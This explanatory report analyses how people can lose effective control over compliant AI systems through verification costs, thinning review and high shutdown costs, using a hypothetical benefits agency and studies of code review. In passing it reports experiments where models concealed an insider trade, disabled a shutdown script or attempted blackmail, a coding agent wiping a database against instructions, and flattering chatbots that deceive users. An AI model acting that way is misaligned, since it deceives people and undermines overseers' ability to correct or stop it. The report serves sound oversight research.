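# How humans could lose control of AI systems that do not resist, deceive or break rules

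## What control is and how it can be lost without a hostile AI

Loss of control is one of the main risks that researchers and regulators associate with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most writing on the subject concerns AI systems that resist, for example by lying to their operators, copying themselves to other computers or blocking their own shutdown. A smaller body of work covers cases in which the system does what people tell it to do and hides nothing, yet the people in charge cannot steer it or do without it. These cases can be called non-adversarial loss of control, and their causes are mostly ordinary, such as cost, speed, workload and habit.

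A hypothetical government agency pays housing and disability benefits. It used to employ 1,000 caseworkers, who each decided about 20 claims a day. An AI system now decides all 20,000. The agency has kept 50 caseworkers as reviewers, and at the old pace they can reread 1,000 decisions a day, or 5%. The system follows every instruction the agency gives it. It has never concealed a decision or made up a reason for one, and the law lets the agency's director switch it off at any time.

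Suppose a reviewer notices that for six weeks the system, without breaking any rule, has misread a common type of tenancy agreement. At 20,000 claims a day, five days a week, it has decided 600,000 claims, and nobody knows how many of them depended on such an agreement. The director could switch the system off this afternoon, but the 50 reviewers can decide only 1,000 claims a day, so a queue would grow by 19,000 claims each working day. The director therefore leaves the system running and asks for a fix. The fix may well work, but being able to switch the system off played no part in the director's decision.

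### Authority, oversight and control

The director has complete formal authority over the system, meaning the recognised right to direct, correct or stop it. But the director's effective authority has shrunk. Effective authority is the practical ability to use that right in time, with enough information and without unacceptable expense or disruption. In the tenancy case none of these three conditions is met, though failing any one would be enough to weaken effective authority.

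In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about using machines "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" (quoted in Nyholm, 2022, *A new control problem?*). Nyholm splits control into several aspects, including whether a thing tracks one's wishes or instructions, whether one understands it, whether one can monitor it, how easily and precisely one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver, for example, can keep control of a car in bad weather when a poor driver would lose it. The benefits agency's system follows instructions well, but the agency is weak on understanding and monitoring it, and its power to stop the system is not robust if it works only in a quiet week.

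Oversight differs from control, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that regulators and researchers often treat them as the same thing. The paper defines control as operational measures, carried out by people or built in as technical limits, that are applied before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight belongs to policy and governance or comes after the event, and it is meant to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. More simply, oversight means watching and assessing what a system does, with or without the power to intervene. The agency's reviewers carry out oversight when they reread past decisions, whereas a rule that held back every large refusal until a caseworker released it would be control.

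Manheim and Homewood add that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control behind it, because detecting a problem is of little use if nobody can act on it. They are also wary of the phrase "human in the loop", since an official whose job is to approve what a computer has already decided provides only the appearance of oversight. The agency could double its oversight by hiring 50 more reviewers and still gain no control if nothing they found could change a decision before it took effect.

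### What control requires

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out that much of the literature on losing control never establishes what control is. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun would rise anyway. Someone who sets out to win the lottery without cheating is not in control either, because nobody can do that reliably. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets the goals (a person, a company or a state) from the system it uses to reach them, which may include machines, employees and the entity itself. They then name four requirements for control.

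To be in control, an entity must be able to set goals and reset them. A tourist who hits a traffic jam on the way to the airport can change the route, then the flight, then the destination, but may lose the whole holiday by refusing to give up the route. Goals can also drift, as when a research community moves from publishing good work to maximising the number of publications. The benefits agency's goal could slowly drift in the same way, from "pay people what the law grants them" to "close 20,000 claims a day", the number on the director's screen.

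The system needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides and intervenes. Sensing often fails without anyone noticing. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app, and so overlooks many elderly passengers who don't use the app. Similarly, the benefits agency learns of mistakes mostly through appeals, so it tends to overlook mistakes that affect claimants who do not appeal.

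Control also requires enough capacity to respond. The available responses must match the disturbances the environment can produce, a condition the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter can be too weak for a blizzard, and one that measures the temperature once a year can't respond to changes in between. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, which is close to the distinction between formal and effective authority. The agency can choose shutdown, for example, but it is hard to imagine circumstances in which it would.

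Finally, any goal of a part that affects the whole must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs its drivers to try to arrive on time, but it need not care whether they also want to learn the guitar. This applies to people as well as machines. If the agency pays a contractor for every claim that the AI closes, the contract makes the contractor a misaligned part.

Chin and colleagues also write their definition as a function. Let f(g, s) take a goal g and a system s, and return "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. An entity controls g if it has some system s for which f(g, s) = yes. The notation makes clear that control of one goal does not carry over to another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. With the same software and staff, the agency controls the goal "decide every claim within a week" but not the goal "find and repay everyone the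 tenancy error harmed".

Whether something is under control therefore depends on whose control is meant and at what level. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep, and the delivery company controls its fleet without steering each truck. Giving up control at a lower level can even protect it at a higher one. An agency whose staff insisted on reading all 20,000 claims, for example, might pay everybody late. Chin and colleagues connect this effect with what the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox. Humans can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when a court receives so much AI-generated fake evidence that it loses control of its cases.

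This definition is broad. Under it, a truck driver with the sun in his eyes has lost some control, and so has a political party that relies on an old poll. Chin and colleagues accept this, and say that such losses have existed for a long time. For judging AI, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether the people who have the right to direct a given system can still do so. If they can't, the four requirements are a list of places to look for the fault.

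### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is the first full edition of a series of scientific assessments backed by governments after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. It defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. It also distinguishes active from passive loss of control, a version of the split between hostile and non-hostile cases. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine people's control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and oversight lapses. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for people to oversee them meaningfully or have an incentive to try. People may also stop checking a system because they trust it and have no duty to check it.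 Competition adds pressure to delegate, since a company or government that delegates less than its rivals may fall behind.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition, keep the distinction in a footnote and devote their chapter on loss of control to the active kind. They also replace the 2025 definition, under which there was "no clear path to regaining control", with one under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The new definition fits the benefits agency better, because its director has a clear but very expensive way to regain control.

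The nearest established term for non-adversarial loss of control is "passive loss", but it is a little narrower because it suggests broad reliance on AI, whereas a single firm can also lose effective authority over a single program. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the broad version. Once AI-run operations set the pace, people need more AI to keep up, until they can no longer remove it from infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. They lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. This is a scenario rather than a finding, and it doesn't show how often organisations reach a point where they cannot turn back.

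Most research has focused on active loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. It judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence, meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limits. The review excluded passive and delegated routes. The tenancy error would have happened even if the agency's AI showed no deception, self-preservation or replication, so the grade has no bearing on the director's problem.

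Severity is a separate matter from cause. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, only 12 of which were concrete enough to price. They sort scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and arrive at three degrees:

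- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

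The agency does not fit this scale well. If one in ten of the 600,000 decisions were wrong by $1,000, the damage would be $60 million. That is far below the threshold, so the error would count as a deviation, but deviations are supposed to be easy to contain. The scale has no category for modest harm that is very hard to interrupt. This is partly because Stix and colleagues could not price persistence separately and used the same economic estimate for both axes, so a scenario with low severity and high persistence could not appear on their graph. They also set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain, but their "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access to cause a disaster once something triggers it, is closer to the agency's position.

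The definition of loss of control affects which events count. Stix and colleagues compare the wording of the 2025 safety report with that of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The European wording could already cover past events, such as a coding system wiping a company's production database after an explicit instruction to change nothing. The safety report's wording excludes that case because the company regained control easily. It is unclear whether either wording covers a model that people can shut down but dare not. A lawyer for the agency would probably say that its director can shut the model down, which is correct on the formal reading.

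### Where the boundary runs

A loss of control is non-adversarial if people lose effective authority over an AI system and three conditions hold:

- The system has not broken its constraints.
- The system has not deceived anyone.
- The system has not pursued goals of its own against its overseers.

The coding system that wiped the database does not meet the first condition. The tenancy error meets all three, because the agency's AI misread a document while doing its assigned work in the permitted way.

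The third condition, the absence of misaligned motivation, depends on whose wishes are the standard, because alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what some party wants. Bengio and colleagues let misalignment mean a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. If society as a whole were always the standard, almost any bad outcome would count as misalignment and the non-adversarial category would be nearly empty, so the standard has to be the overseers' intentions. Uuk and colleagues, who also define alignment relative to a party, hold that a system robustly aligned to its developers remains controllable. That is plausible if control means that the system will comply with an order, but much less so if it means that someone knows which order to give and can give it without unacceptable losses.

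People can lose effective control of an AI system that isn't hostile in roughly three ways. Checking or withdrawing the system may become too expensive or disruptive for the people in charge. Reviewers may see only a small share of its work, say 5%, and miss the errors in the rest. Or budgets, job descriptions and procedures may change, by lawful steps, until the system in fact makes the decisions. When this happens across whole societies, it is called gradual disempowerment. Each of these problems can worsen the others. For example, an agency that cuts its caseworkers to save money has fewer people to review the system's work and too few to replace it if it is shut down.

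Some cases test the boundary.

A company might train a chatbot on users' ratings and, because users rate praise highly, end up with one that praises everything. The chatbot breaks no rule, but it may still deceive. Both safety reports define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not it is intended. A chatbot that leaves people convinced that their bad business plans are good meets this definition, so it falls outside this report's scope. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A chatbot that mentions only true and pleasant things, and leaves nobody with a false belief, is harder to classify. It is within scope if users can no longer get a frank opinion by asking for one. If they still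 can, they have kept control and simply prefer compliments.

*An AI that honestly shortlists options.* The director asks for ways to shorten the queue, and the AI cuts 400 possibilities to five, with accurate reasons for each. The director chooses freely among the five. The AI has deceived no one, but it has agenda control, meaning power over which options reach the people who decide. Human advisers have this power too, so it is weak evidence by itself that the director has lost control. The choice has shifted to the AI if the director has no practical way to inspect the other 395 options, or have the AI sort them by a different criterion, before the decision is due.

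Suppose a ruler uses obedient AI against citizens. On the safety reports' definitions, no loss of control has occurred, because the ruler still controls the systems. On Chin and colleagues' definition, the citizens have lost a great deal of control, because they can no longer set and reach goals that they used to reach. Both descriptions are accurate, but the ordinary name for this is tyranny, and the remedy is to limit the ruler's power. The case does become a loss of control over AI if the constitution gives a court the right to halt the system, but the court would need years to read the records before it could rule. The court has then lost effective authority over the system, however much control the ruler keeps.

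People can leave a system unwatched without losing control of it. If nobody checks a thermostat, for example, the people in the room still notice when they are cold and can easily turn the dial, and the designers have already limited what the device may do. Manheim and Homewood give the similar case of fuel-injector pumps, which run too fast for human oversight but which engineers control through strict limits fixed in advance. People would not have the same control over an unchecked thermostat in a vaccine store without an alarm, because spoilt vaccine looks much like good vaccine and a fault could go unnoticed.

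### When delegation becomes loss

People can hand over a task without losing control of it. In Nyholm's example, a passenger with a willing chauffeur still indirectly controls where the car goes. But Nyholm also says that people can lose control by giving it away, in cases like that of the experimental self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver on board. Revocability (whether people can take control back) and informed consent help distinguish the two kinds of case.

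A delegation is revocable if the person who made it could take the task back in time and without unacceptable losses. The benefits agency could easily do so in the first month of its AI system, because the 1,000 caseworkers are still at their desks. Some years later it no longer can, though the software may be the same. No particular day marks the change, since each caseworker's departure made it only slightly harder to take the work back. Revocability is therefore a matter of degree, which is awkward for law because legal rules tend to require a date.

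Consent is informed if the people who handed over the task knew what they were giving up, including how hard it would be to take the task back. The minister who approved the system may have understood the trial but not foreseen the redundancies. When control is lost through small, sensible steps, people can consent to each step without consenting to the overall result. The next minister inherited the system, and the claimants, who bear its errors, had no say in these decisions.

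A legislature that knowingly and irrevocably handed all benefit decisions to a machine would have given informed consent and still lost control. The idea is not entirely fanciful, since the *International AI Safety Report* records the view of some AI researchers that humanity should cede control to superior AI systems. The legislature's consent might make the loss legitimate for the people who gave it, but later voters would live under it without having agreed. Consent therefore bears on who, if anyone, has a right to complain, but revocability is the better test of whether control has been lost.

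### Whether there was control, and whether it was good

Nyholm argues that control is not always worth having, because its value depends on who controls whom or what. Many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself, while control over another person is usually bad in itself. On Nyholm's account, an organisation that acts through its AI systems can regard control of them as a form of self-control, and it deserves criticism for lacking self-control if it cannot manage them. Nyholm finds it more dubious to want complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person, because this symbolises control over a person, even if robots are unlikely to become moral persons themselves.

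Control can also be excessive or unsafe. Nyholm borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys a passenger's order to stop and halts in the middle of a highway. Nyholm agrees that control of ordinary tools is typically useful and its loss typically risky, and a claims system is surely an ordinary tool. Excessive control could still be a problem at the agency, where a minister with perfect command of the system could order it to refuse unpopular claimants. Effective authority is a more modest aim. It requires that somebody with the right to correct or stop the system can do so, and it allows courts and statutes to limit what anyone may order.

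A more radical objection is that humanity had no control to lose. Lee (2024), in *Are We In Control?*, argues that technology arises largely through a chaotic evolutionary process and changes together with human society, so even a series of wholly ethical design decisions gives little assurance about the outcome. The earlier essay *Are We Losing Control?* describes humans as the agents of mutation in this process, who have much less control over the results than they think. Chin and colleagues discuss a related position in social theory, that outsiders can only perturb a social system and never command it. They reply that someone who understands a system well enough to intervene and reliably get the desired result has imperfect but meaningful control. Without the word "control", we could not distinguish people who can steer a system from people who cannot.

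The reply works for the benefits agency. When the agency had 1,000 caseworkers, it could drop a faulty procedure and keep deciding claims with another. It can no longer do that, and this comparison holds whether or not anyone ever controlled technology as a whole. The reply is weaker for humanity, because nobody has measured how much control people had over the course of technology before AI, so it is hard to say how much they could lose.

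## When checking AI work costs more than it saves

The benefits agency kept only 50 of its 1,000 caseworkers as reviewers. Even a careful manager could have calculated a similar number, because each check costs money and most find nothing wrong.

### How a check stops paying

Suppose, for illustration, that rereading a decision costs $8 in reviewer time, that reviewers spot 60% of the wrong decisions they reread, and that an error costs $600 on average in wrong payments, appeals and hardship. If 5% of the AI system's decisions are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.60 × $600 = $18 on average. After paying the reviewer, the agency saves an average of $10 per check, so it should check every decision.

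Now the vendor improves the system, and the error rate falls to 0.5%. A check still costs $8 but saves only $1.80 on average. Rereading all 20,000 decisions would cost $160,000 a day and prevent $36,000 of harm. Routine checks lose money once the error rate falls below about 2.2%, so making the system more reliable removed the financial case for them.

Rare disasters hardly change the result. Suppose that, on top of the ordinary errors, one decision in a million causes a $1 million loss, such as when a family wrongly loses its home and someone is badly hurt. That adds $1 to the expected cost of each decision and 60 cents to the value of a check, raising that value to $2.40. Over a year of 5 million decisions, the agency can expect five such disasters, and full checking would prevent three. But full checking would cost $40 million and save $12 million, so an agency that counts only money will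 accept the disasters.

This may be the right choice, since $28 million would pay for a lot of housing. But the calculation leaves out two things that matter for control. One is that the agency knows its error rate is 0.5% only because somebody has been checking. If the checks stop and a software update pushes the rate back up to 5%, checking would again save more than it costs, but nobody would know. The director would still have the authority to correct the system but would lack the information needed to do it.

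The calculation also ignores the fact that errors come in clusters. It treats each wrong decision as a separate accident, but the tenancy error was one misreading repeated many times. If a misreading causes 20 wrong decisions a day, a reviewer who recognises the pattern 20 working days early saves $240,000, enough to pay for 30,000 checks. Some checking is therefore worth far more than $1.80 a check. Checking a small random sample would capture part of that value, though sampling has its own weaknesses.

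The agency's incentive to check also depends on who pays for the errors. If $500 of the $600 falls on claimants, as debts and missed rent, the agency loses only $100 per error. Even at the old error rate of 5%, a check would then save the agency $3 and cost it $8. The agency would have no financial reason to check, even though each check would save the agency and claimants a combined $18.

### A model of costly verification

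In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this reasoning to a whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.) They place all tasks on a line from 0 to 1 and give each task two costs.

The cost to automate a task is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P)),

where H is the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a firm's private data. More computing power lowers this cost for every task at once. Automation pays when c_A is less than the human wage, w.

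The cost to verify a task is

c_H = w × t / S,

where w is now the wage of the expert who checks, S is the expert's experience and t is the feedback delay, the time until the truth about the outcome comes out. The delay is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment in a start-up. It may seem odd to multiply a wage by a delay, since nobody sits watching an investment for years. The authors' reason is that whoever approves the work remains answerable for it until the result comes in, and experts charge for carrying that risk.

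Experienced experts can check work faster because they can often foresee the outcome, but they also charge more. If wages rise with the square of experience, a checker with twice the experience earns four times as much. Even if that checker needs only half the time, the check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect some of the most demanding work to be the least affordable to check.

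Each task also has a verification budget, B, the most anyone will pay to check it. For the benefits agency, c_H stayed at $8 while the sensible budget fell from $18 to $1.80.

Tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether each of the two costs is within its limit. The table applies these zones to an imaginary economy of 100 tasks, of which AI can affordably do 70 and people can affordably verify 50.

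| Zone | Cheap for AI to do? | Affordable to verify? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 30 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 40 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 20 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 10 |

The verifiable share is the safe industrial zone, here 30%. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably, here 70 − 50 = 20 points. The amount of AI work that people cannot verify affordably is the runaway risk zone, 40 tasks, or twice the gap. The gap is smaller because it subtracts the 20 artisan tasks, which people can check affordably but AI cannot yet do affordably. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that the two figures converge once AI can do everything affordably, which in this example would make both 50.

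The model predicts that the gap will grow, because computing power scales like an industrial product while people gain experience slowly. The supply of experience may even shrink if automation takes away the junior work that provides it.

Why would a firm use AI on tasks it can't afford to verify? In the model, the firm chooses its verification budget to minimise the sum of two things, its spending on checks and the liability it expects from unchecked work. Expected liability is

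ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L,

where ℓ is the price the firm actually pays for harm, τ is how well the AI is aligned with human intent (from 0 to 1), s is the verifiable share and L is the amount of AI labour. The best budget rises with ℓ and with L. If ℓ is close to zero because the harm falls on other people, the budget collapses to the minimum. The firm keeps the savings from automation and passes on the risk, as the agency did when claimants bore $500 of each error.

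The best checking budget also falls as τ rises, because better alignment makes unchecked work less harmful. This is the agency's result with alignment in place of the error rate, and it holds even for a firm that pays for all the damage it causes.

Catalini and colleagues do not measure any of this. They take wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given, so their model shows how a verification shortage could arise but not how large it would be or how soon it might come. It also treats each task as either affordable to verify or not, when in practice people can check more or less thoroughly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how deeply to check, from a glance for obvious mistakes to redoing the work or consulting an expert. Even then, the best choice can change abruptly, as it does in the agency's case. At an error rate of 2.3% it is worth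 rereading everything, and at 2.1% it is worth rereading nothing, so a small improvement in the software could justify closing the review office.

### Innocent errors and misaligned agents

Catalini and colleagues also argue that AI agents working in the unverified zone will drift from human intent, learn to satisfy measurable targets at the expense of what people wanted, and develop preferences of their own. They cite experiments in which models concealed an insider trade, disabled a shutdown script or attempted blackmail. In their equations, alignment decays at a rate proportional to the measurability gap unless people keep working to maintain it.

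The argument about checking depends only on work that takes little effort to produce and a lot to check, and on a system that is sometimes wrong. The tenancy error is an example, and the AI that made it had no hidden aim. The experiments tested what models do in constructed situations involving active loss of control, so they don't show that a lack of checking causes drift. The decay rate is an assumption.

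The model's measure of harm also handles innocent errors poorly. The amount of harmful AI work is (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, which is zero whenever alignment is perfect, however little anyone checks. In the model, a perfectly aligned system that misreads tenancy agreements would therefore do no harm. Defining "alignment" to cover every mistake would fix this, but the word would then no longer distinguish a system with the wrong aims from one that reads badly. For non-adversarial loss of control, it is better to keep the two cost curves and replace 1 − τ with an ordinary error rate.

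### Evidence from programmers

Programming is a good test of the argument because programmers use AI heavily and their work leaves detailed records. A programmer proposes a change to the code in a "pull request". A colleague usually reviews it, and someone then merges it into the product. If the change causes trouble, a programmer can revert (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Because developers adopted AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed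 the same.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself raised the number by a factor of 1.46, which is less than the total increase. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that people were not splitting up their work to hit the target.

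The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

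The company had enough money for AI, and its spending on one coding tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. But the people who could judge the code ran short of time, and their time is the scarce input in Catalini and colleagues' model.

But the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues also looked at what developers did in the one or two weeks after merging AI-written code, and found them no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. If human review had been catching a lot of obviously broken code, that code should have shown up in these figures once there was less review. The figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and they are consistent with the company having dropped checks that were not worth doing.

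Revert rates are much weaker evidence that nothing got through. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. Security holes that nobody has exploited yet and working code that no one on the staff understands don't produce reverts. Having fewer people read the code could even lower the number of reverts, because fewer problems would be noticed. A paper by He and colleagues makes a similar point, describing reverts and follow-up fixes as short-term metrics that miss defects, incidents and the difficulty of maintaining the code later. A steady appeal rate at the benefits agency would be weak evidence for the same reason.

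Review thinned out across the company because there was more code to review, not because reviewers went easier on code that AI wrote. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely than others to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often people reviewed each other's public code at 224 organisations that develop AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among contributors the study classed as operators of agent fleets, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their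 rate was already low in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so some of the gap between them and other contributors comes from the people and their projects.

When checking takes a lot of effort, it can instead slow the work down. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

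Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks at the later stages, including review. They fit a production model to the data and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output from one stage and human effort at the next. A value below 1 means that more of one input cannot easily make up for a lack of the other. In the fitted model, even unlimited output from one stage would raise the next stage's output by at most about 59% if human effort there stayed fixed.

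The study did not measure the quality of review, and it covers only activity in public projects. Design, testing and deciding what to build could also hold back releases. The estimate for releases is also the least certain. For agents that work alongside the programmer, the estimated rise in releases was 29% among adopters of Claude Code and close to zero among adopters of OpenAI's Codex.

The two studies are more compatible than they look from their headline numbers, because they make different assumptions about unreviewed work. In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it, so unreviewed work waits, whereas in Catalini and colleagues' model it goes out anyway. An organisation that lets the work wait loses some of AI's speed but keeps control. The company studied by He and colleagues did some of both. Its pull requests took longer to get through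 the process, but it kept up with the volume mainly by bypassing human reviewers, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically.

None of this amounts to a loss of control at that company. As far as the data show, its managers could restore compulsory human review next week and accept slower output. The study shows how quickly review can decline when output doubles at a company with generous budgets and many new projects, but it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

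### Whether checking will stay expensive

This argument applies only where checking AI work remains laborious, and some work is easy to check. The clearest case is a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A small, trusted program checks that each step follows from the ones before, and it does so with little effort whether a student or a machine wrote the proof. People still have to agree that the formal statement means what they think it means. Catalini and colleagues put proofs and protein structures in a class of "easy verification", where people can safely use an answer without understanding how the AI found it.

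Other fields can use this method where they can write down in advance what counts as correct. The benefits agency could encode the payment rules and have a program confirm that every award follows from the recorded facts. That would catch errors in applying the rules at almost no cost. It would not have caught the tenancy error, because the system made that mistake when it recorded facts from the agreement, and the award followed correctly from those facts. Checking that step requires reading the agreement again.

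The obvious cheaper checker is another AI system. Suppose an AI check costs 4 cents and, like the human reviewer, finds 60% of errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, each check saves $1.80 on average, so on price alone the agency should buy it. Catalini and colleagues include this option by setting the cost of verification to the lower of the human cost and a computing cost that falls as computing power grows.

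One objection is that the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) sets out the statistics. If two checkers each miss 40% of errors and fail independently, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they miss the same errors, together they still miss 40%, so the second adds nothing. The paper argues that a model reviewing code from its own model family misses nearly the same errors, especially without an outside specification, because it can then check only whether the code is consistent with itself, not whether it does what anyone intended.

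Suppose that 60 of the agency's 100 daily errors are random slips and 40 come from a misreading that both systems share. The AI checker would remove the 60 slips and approve the 40 misreadings. The error rate would fall to 0.2%, so a human check would save only 72 cents. The agency would then have even less reason to pay people to check, although only an independent reader would catch the errors that remain.

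Buying the checker from a different company can help only so much, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Forecasting is a harsh test, though, because an event that surprises everybody produces shared errors even among forecasters who think differently. The human figures also come from other questions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would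 agree a third of the time.

More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors in that analysis. Progress alone is therefore less likely to fix the problem, though better models also make fewer errors to share. Because the correlation is only partial, a second model still catches some defects that the first one misses, and at 4 cents a check it doesn't need to catch many to be worthwhile. Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty for shared errors is large. The evidence shows that errors overlap a good deal, but not how much harm the overlap does in ordinary work such as reviewing code or benefit claims. The company in He and colleagues' study is a live trial of AI review, but its flat revert rate can't settle how much harm the overlap does, for the reasons already given.

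Shared errors are harder to deal with when a task has no agreed standard of correctness. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses AI systems that do safety research, where many questions are too vague to test directly. It argues that AI-written research is likely to contain systematic errors that human reviewers are unlikely to catch, especially if they have to review a lot of it quickly. It also describes a failure that can occur even when every individual result is sound. If ten reports each have an estimated 5% chance of being wrong but all rest on the same doubtful assumption, they can all be wrong together, so their agreement provides little extra reassurance.

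Some results also take years to appear, and no checker can speed them up. The drug thalidomide, one of Catalini and colleagues' examples, went into use before anyone had established its long-term effects. A benefits agency that refuses a disability claim because it expects the claimant to recover may have to wait three years to learn whether it was right. In the model, this delay multiplies the cost of human verification, while the cost of AI verification depends only on computing. An AI checker is cheap on such a task because it gives an opinion without waiting for the outcome. Its opinion may be good, and may catch a misread medical report, but it can't confirm whether the claimant will recover.

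Human caseworkers also made disability decisions whose results appeared years later, and agencies rarely went back to check them. But 1,000 caseworkers made different mistakes, and some of those mistakes cancelled out or were noticed when two caseworkers disagreed. A single AI system can apply one mistaken view of recovery to every claim. If the agency discovers the mistake after three years, the system will have decided 15 million claims of all kinds, and the agency will have to review every disability claim among them.

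## When switching an AI system off costs too much

When a reviewer at the benefits agency reports a serious fault, the director can leave the AI system running until the vendor repairs it, or switch it off. A director who wants to keep losses as small as possible will switch it off only if

H > W,

where H is the harm expected from leaving the system on and W is the withdrawal cost. The withdrawal cost is everything lost by taking the system out of use, including lost output, rebuilding and ground lost to rivals. H covers only harm that a shutdown would avoid, so it is smaller if caseworkers would make some of the same mistakes or if a repair is due soon.

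Under this rule, the director tolerates any harm up to W. If W rises from $100,000 to $3 million, a fault that does $2 million of damage no longer leads to a shutdown, although the system and the director's legal powers have not changed. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) makes the related point that designing AI to let people turn it off helps only if they can judge when to do so and then act, and that they may be tempted to keep it on for its benefits.

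### The backlog

Suppose the agency prepares for a shutdown by doubling its 50 reviewers to 100. They are out of practice at deciding claims from scratch, so each manages 16 a day instead of 20. Together they could decide 1,600 of the 20,000 claims that arrive each day, so the backlog would grow by 18,400 a day. To keep up, the agency would need 1,250 caseworkers, which is more than it employed before it had AI.

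Suppose also that the repair takes 10 working days, and that each claim in the queue costs $3 for every working day it waits, in late rent, phone calls and emergency loans. The queue reaches 184,000 claims by the tenth day. Over the 10 days, claims wait a total of about a million working days, which costs about $3 million, even if the repaired system then clears the queue at once. At $600 per error, as before, a shutdown is worth this cost only if it prevents more than about 500 errors a day, or 2.5% of all claims. When the 1,000 caseworkers still worked there, a shutdown would have created no queue, so a much smaller fault would have justified one.

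A slower repair makes a shutdown harder to justify. If the repair takes 20 days instead of 10, the harm from errors doubles, but the harm from waiting almost quadruples because the queue grows every day. The agency would then tolerate about 970 errors a day rather than shut the system down.

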